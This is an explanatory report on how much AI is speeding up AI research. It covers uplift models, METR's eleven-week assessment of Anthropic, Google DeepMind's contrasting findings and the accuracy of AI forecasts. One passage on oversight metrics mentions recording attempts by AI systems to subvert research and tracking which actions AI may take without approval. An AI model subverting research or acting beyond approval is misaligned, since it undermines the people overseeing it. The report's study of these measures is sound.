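research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they now produce 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, which gives the square root of 8, or 2.83.

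The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. Kwa shows that the answer hardly changes if the true elasticity is higher or lower, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
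| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

An eightfold increase in code output implies a similar uplift whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers soon have as much code as they can use and spend their time on other work. They would then produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free nearly half their working time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend almost all their time coding, so a fourfold speed-up in coding is enough to explain the increase.

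The result is much more sensitive to β. The power 8^β falls to 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, and to about 1.9 if they spent 30%. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable, and concedes that a fuller analysis should vary β.

Lines of code may also be worth less than they used to be, because AI often writes more of them to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase in output per person by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code and an uplift of 2.1. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, the same correction gives 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already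 writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level.

Some of the extra code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Researchers may also write more code than they need because working with AI is fun. One reader replied to Kwa that AI lets a team test more product ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before.

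Kwa's final estimate of about 2.5 leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or writing. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The argument makes an uplift close to 1 hard to believe, but it does not establish that uplift is above 2. Two moderate corrections, to 4.4 times as much useful code and 40% of time spent coding, would bring the uplift from code down to 1.8.

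### From faster people to faster progress

Doubling what each researcher produces does not double the pace of AI progress. Research also needs compute for experiments, and some progress comes from training larger models. Speeding up one stage of the work can also create a backlog at another. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck now that its engineers produce so much code.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its AI progress was "well short of" twice as fast as it would be without AI. It estimated that doubling the pace would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed. If it meant the fourfold gain in its staff poll, the required uplift would be about 40-fold. Anthropic did not publish its calculation, but its estimate implies that progress rises much more slowly than uplift. If progress is proportional to uplift raised to a fixed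 power, that power must be about 0.19, because 40^0.19 is about 2. A fourfold uplift would then make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research is

pace of research = (uplift)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

With compute unchanged, a fourfold uplift makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs, which AI assistance does not speed up. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. For overall progress to be twice as fast, research has to be 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 5.3. The table compares this formula with the one implied by Anthropic's statement.

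| Uplift | Pace of progress, Greenblatt | Pace of progress, implied by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Most of the gap comes from how much weight each side gives to people's work. That weight is the exponent on uplift, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling progress takes an uplift of 3.7 at an exponent of 0.7 and 21 at 0.3. Anthropic's figure of 40 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25 in the same formula, just below Greenblatt's range. The dispute is therefore largely about how much a shortage of experiments holds researchers back, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle with their data.

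The two sides may also mean different things by uplift. Greenblatt's formula uses *serial labour acceleration*. An acceleration of 4 means that AI helps the company as much as if, without AI, everyone did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Having four times as many staff would help much less, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Doing last week's tasks four times as fast would also help much less if some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI had made them quick. Greenblatt's own guess for Mythos Preview was about 1.55, and an acceleration of 4 would have been reason to expect full automation of AI research much sooner.

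Anthropic's estimate might make sense if it referred only to poll answers. Employees who answered "40 times" might have a true acceleration of about 5 times. Greenblatt allows for this reading and asks Anthropic whether it is correct.

Kwa uses the same exponents but gives a lower threshold, an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa asks when research alone would go twice as fast, whereas Greenblatt also counts progress from larger training runs. A company that sets a safety threshold at "twice as fast" needs to specify which it means.

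Later evidence has not settled the disagreement. Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of 2.9 when applied to the 12-fold self-reports of October 2026, while Anthropic's implied formula gives 1.6. METR estimated a pace of about 2 for the company as a whole, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

### Better indicators

METR advises companies to ask about value rather than speed, and to survey managers or people who study productivity rather than individual engineers and researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, on the grounds that no single one tracks automation reliably.

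Several of them would fill gaps in the evidence above. Software that records how researchers spend their time would show how much of it still goes to coding, which Kwa had to guess. Controlled comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together would show whether human involvement still improves the result. If the organisers set the tasks, participants could not hold back the ones they wanted to do with AI. But such trials are expensive, and their results depend on the participants' skill.

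Company accounts offer indirect signs of automation. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number of researchers, the share of compute that goes to running AI systems internally, and the share of research spending that goes to compute instead of people. The last measure is ambiguous because it would also rise if a company bought more chips for larger experiments.

Other metrics concern whether people can still oversee the work. A company could count the defects in AI-written code and analysis by how closely people had reviewed it, list the actions AI systems may take without approval, and record attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Surveys could also compare uplift between teams to show whether AI speeds up work on new capabilities more than safety work. Some metrics are more informative in combination. For example, Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if AI played a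 growing part in major decisions while defects in its work were increasing.

Companies may not want to publish the more sensitive numbers, such as how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps release only totals for the whole industry. Outside groups can already estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources.

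## Is AI progress at the leading companies speeding up?

Anthropic has probably improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR reached that estimate after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, and it thinks AI tools caused most of the change. Google DeepMind reports no significant speed-up in its research, but the two companies measure progress so differently that both findings could be right.

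### How to detect a change of pace

Analysts usually start by plotting capability scores against dates. They choose a date, fit one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divide the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the date and by 20 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 2. An analyst who tries many dates and reports only the most striking result will find apparent accelerations in ordinary noise.

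The answer also depends on which subjects the index tests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have done better in software engineering, and worse in mathematics, than their general scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would suggest. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. If it is, Claude will seem to improve faster on an index weighted toward mathematics than on one weighted toward programming.

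The whole industry's growth can speed up even if no single company's does. Todd describes this effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic came to make up more of the total. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

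A chart of the best score so far can show progress speeding up even when no company is accelerating. When a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one, the record starts to rise at the faster company's rate. To find out whether a company is accelerating, an analyst has to compare its current rate of improvement with its earlier rate.

### What the public trends show

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for an industry-wide acceleration by comparing eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It judged them mainly by how accurately they predicted scores up to six months ahead. It applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the programming benchmark WeirdML.

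On the first three measures, progress since 2023 sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two separate lines gave the best predictions, one for *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

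WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning (RL) on such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

Time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. That shortens their doubling time from roughly seven and a half months to a little over three and a half. The essay calls it slightly suspicious that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) is also growing about tenfold a year. One explanation it offers is that developers are letting models compute for longer on each task, which might raise time horizons only temporarily.

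These accelerations began around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI tools could do little to speed up AI research. More likely causes are new training methods that people devised and the use of more computation per answer. A steeper trend alone therefore does not show that AI is speeding up its own development. Analysts also have to rule out other causes, which is difficult without data from inside the companies.

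### One model above the line

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Eight models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, had set a trend of about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of it. Anthropic compared the trend's slope before and after the jump, but did not treat this as proof that AI had transformed its research. It judged that AI was still speeding up progress by well under a factor of two.

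A single model is a poor basis for a new slope because the result depends so heavily on where the new line begins. Suppose the line starts on the old trend T years before Mythos Preview and runs straight to the new score. Its slope, as a multiple of the old one, is then

1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T).

The table shows this ratio for several starting points. The last column repeats the calculation as if Mythos Preview had scored two points lower.

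| New line starts | Acceleration | Acceleration with a score 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months earlier | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 months earlier | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months earlier | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 12 months earlier | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Someone could therefore use the same model to claim that the pace of progress had risen by less than half or that it had more than tripled. Todd adds that Mythos Preview may have had an unusually large training run. A one-off increase in compute would lift one model above the trend line without making later models improve any faster.

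Anthropic reported that the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was about one point above the old trend line, within the usual scatter. This does not show that progress had returned to normal, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and did not advance Anthropic's frontier. Anthropic therefore left it out of the slope calculation.

The jump was also smaller on some outside tests. According to pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview's score on Microsoft's cybersecurity benchmark CTI-REALM-50 was almost exactly in line with the existing trend. The article also finds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tied with Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. These results concern hacking rather than general ability, so they don't contradict Anthropic's index, but they are a reason not to rely on one company's benchmarks.

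### Anthropic's two risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR criticized the staff survey and also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

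METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report.

METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, and that the report's overall argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also points out that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other indicators that would reveal a change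 sooner.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did discuss partial acceleration. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

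"Not yet 2" and "about 2" can describe the same estimate but give readers different impressions. METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

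### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based that review on a much larger investigation, which it published on the same day in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated, how much of the change AI caused, and what might stop it from accelerating further. METR's staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

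Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and answers. It also shared historical data on pretraining and RL efficiency and on training compute in different areas, as well as its forecasts for a future model. Other records covered staff numbers, individual employees' contributions to progress, code output, spending on AI agents, and research that AI had done on its own. thezvi reproduces METR's list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and reports that the full assessment ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can see the main benchmark result but cannot check much of what shaped METR's overall judgement.

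METR's main benchmark result is that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The table compares this figure with other estimates.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
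| The same estimate under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

METR got a higher figure than Anthropic because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. With these models included, the trend line no longer depends on a single model, which largely solves the problem that Mythos Preview posed in April. Thezvi argues that the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

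The confidence interval reflects the scatter of scores around the lines under one set of analytical choices. It does not cover the possibility that those choices are wrong, so other reasonable analyses can give results as low as 1.1. Bot Mutiny reports METR's explanation that the lower figure of 1.4 arises either because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

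Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that progress had roughly doubled in pace on *well-specified tasks*, which have clear goals and results that are easy to check. This overall judgement combines the benchmark scores with the interviews and the redacted data, and METR reports considerable disagreement about it within the team. METR had reason to be sceptical of a large acceleration because ideas become harder to find and progress relies on growing compute. To speed up that much, the company would probably have needed a notable increase in some other input.

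### What caused the acceleration?

Anthropic's training compute may have kept growing, but METR is confident that its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change. If compute contributed the same amount of progress per year as before, everything else must have sped up by more than the overall factor of 1.9. Davidson and Houlden's simulations assume that compute used to supply half of all progress. In that case, the other half would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.4 times the old total pace, making it 2.8 times as fast. If compute supplied only a third, the rest would have to be about 2.4 times as fast.

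METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Staff members' estimates of their own productivity are consistent with this, but METR gave them little weight.

People still run the research, and METR heard that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them. METR also heard that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. The feedback METR measured is therefore partial recursive self-improvement (RSI), still far from fully autonomous RSI.

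Progress can be twice as fast as in the past without AI having doubled it, because other factors may also have contributed. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.72 times the old rate. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it otherwise would be. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, that factor would be about 1.3. These calculations leave out any help AI was already giving in the earlier period, so its true effect may be larger.

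METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop further progress within the next 12 months. It saw no evidence that limits on better algorithms, compute for training and experiments, or data would be decisive, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and METR is not confident in its current view. Anthropic also redacted details of this part of the analysis, which matters because returns to research and the availability of experiments are the most needed inputs for modeling take-off.

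### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

METR gives three reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. Causes other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's research than METR allowed for. AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where RL works especially well. And Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the recent rate look faster by comparison. If the normal rate for that period was 25% higher, for example, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

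The estimate of the acceleration could also be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and a line fitted to the whole year would partly average out that rise. More of the research process may soon be automated, which would speed up progress again. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the real-world effects of Anthropic's models. The company's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so new scores increasingly depend on the few tasks that models still fail.

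The focus on checkable tasks is probably the most serious of these problems. The measures in which Epoch AI found acceleration were also dominated by mathematics and programming, so the two results may share the same bias. Progress on open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction, could have sped up much less. That would also limit how much the acceleration speeds up further AI research, since companies need people to choose directions until AI can do it well.

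Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence, because much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers with most of the data they had asked for still could not say whether the pace of AI progress had risen by a third or tripled. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the full statement.

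METR's independence had limits too. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. Neither fact suggests that the estimate is wrong in a particular direction, but without the compute check, it remains unclear whether safety research is getting a similar boost.

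### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself a few weeks earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on the model of that name, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process of developing a model. The report also finds that AI is automating some parts of research while people remain involved.

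Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and greater investment by the organisation.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps build its successors, the partial kind of RSI that METR found at Anthropic.

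OpenAI has said more clearly where it is heading than how fast. The Indian Express quotes its statement that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. The steep rise in its researchers' use of coding models doesn't show whether progress is speeding up, because usage is an input to research and doesn't measure how much faster the resulting models improve. To estimate OpenAI's acceleration, outsiders would need something like the scores of unreleased models that Anthropic showed METR.

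### Do the companies differ, or only their measurements?

Google's two statements conflict less than they seem to if AI is helping the company maintain its pace. In Jones's growth equation, progress slows when research effort stays the same, because ideas become harder to find. AI could supply the extra effort needed to keep progress steady. It would then be a major factor in every new model, even though a chart of capability would still show a straight line. Nobody could tell from that chart how much slower Google's progress would have been without AI.

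More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either. A company that releases a model every three months instead of every six, with half as much improvement each time, improves its models no faster over a year. Epoch AI corrected for release frequency in its analysis. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after Google's October report, or using a looser standard than the report.

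Some of the difference between the companies could still be real. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, while Google named extra compute as one reason for its above-trend model. If both are right, AI assistance has changed Anthropic's pace more than Google's. Anthropic might use AI more effectively in research, or have stronger internal models. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models is only weak evidence of a real difference, because both of METR's explanations for that figure concern measurement.

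Timing may also explain part of the difference between Google and Anthropic. Google in October was in a similar position to Anthropic in April, with one model above a steady trend and other plausible causes. Anthropic's acceleration became much clearer only after three more internal models. If the next few Gemini models are also above the old trend line, without faster growth in compute, Google's record will look much like the one METR found at Anthropic. If they return to the line, extra compute will be the better explanation for Gemini 4 Argon's result.

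## How accurate have forecasts by developers and outsiders been?

Since early 2025, AI has mostly progressed faster than outside forecasters expected and a little slower than the heads of AI companies expected. Forecasts of take-off are harder to judge because few of the predicted dates have arrived, and some of the best-known forecasters changed theirs by several years during 2026.

### How to score a forecast

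A common measure of forecast accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. The median forecasts gave OpenAI a 60% chance of raising its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy, and 30% in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The mean squared error of these forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

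A forecast needs a date and an agreed test, or its author can always claim that the event has happened or is still to come. A conditional forecast also can't be scored unless its condition is met. For example, in a pilot study described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

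### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The table combines some of that evidence with Epoch AI's survey results and public statements from AI companies. Revenue figures are annualised: they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Forecaster | Forecast or goal | Outcome | Result |
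|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | More than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Too fast |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, 2025 | AI handles tasks lasting days in 2026 | Time horizon of at least 16 hours by April 2026 | About right |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
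| OpenAI, October 2025 | Goal of an AI research intern by September 2026 | Date passed, no agreed test | Unclear |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Goal of an AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due | Open |
| Survey of 421 people | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| Same survey | 40% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Right |
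| Same survey | 62% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| Same survey | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Most of a forecasting panel | Time horizon of 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
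| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow by 28 years |

Amodei's forecast did not specify whose code it covered or how to count it. At Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code until early 2025. The company's leaders have estimated that Claude now writes 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Counting only merged code, the forecast was at least eight months too early. It was still much closer than a forecast of little change would have been.

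Todd found that company leaders were generally only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months took between six and 18. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Stretching that forecast in the same proportion gives a range from late 2026 to early 2031, though a pattern found in short forecasts may not hold for a long one. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Greenblatt credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but wanted it to be more precise and to include intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

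OpenAI's two dates are goals rather than forecasts. Altman called the 2028 date an internal goal and added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). A company can reasonably set a goal that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, so whether it meets the goal would not show how well it forecasts.

Outsiders made their largest errors in mathematics. The 2054 estimate was the median of a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and it concerned problems as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026, and *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of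 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also assumed low benchmark scores would rise by equal steps, when they tend to grow exponentially. A score of 2% that doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, while one that gains two points every six months reaches only 10%.

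Forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted benchmark results more accurately than effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated by a factor of about three how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so short-term accuracy did not show which group was right about the longer term.

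Earlier panels had similar difficulties. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares expert surveys from 2016 and 2022 with events. In the 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes by 2025, but Asterisk dates that achievement to 2021. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a large 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would confirm the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030. That forecast will have been far off if the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are right, since by April 2025 all three had predicted AGI within five years.

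### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

The best-known outside forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI agents automate programming and then AI research by 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo had written an earlier forecast in 2021, covering the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that forecast could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

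The scenario used 2027 because its authors thought that was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. The most likely year can differ from the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total reaches 50%. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a newer median, and so exaggerated how much later the authors' forecasts had become.

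But the medians changed a lot. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland thought AI would have a 50% chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
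| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |

The November entries are approximate, since the authors gave only a range for the group, a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

The delay in late 2025 came partly from a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that this model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one did, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either had expected.

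AI Futures Project also compared its own scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. The scenario was wrong that China would merge its AI projects, and it overstated the leading companies' security. It also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion.

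The August update introduced a simple way to forecast automated coding from uplift, which assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that uplift would be 20 at full automation. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The update also gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, based on Anthropic's staff surveys, which moves the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo got dates close to May 2028 from two other methods and considered this some reason for more confidence, but all three methods used his own guesses as inputs.

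METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before then surprised the whole group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI had raised the company's pace to 1.7 times its historical level, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. If METR was right, the group's low estimates of early speed-ups, which had helped push their forecast dates back in 2025, now looked like a mistake.

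All the authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when limited to simulations that matched METR's estimate. Much of the evidence behind these dates comes from Anthropic, so an error in the company's data could affect several of them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

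### Other forecasts of the speed-up

Greenblatt's forecasts erred in both directions. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025), but GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. For 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi.

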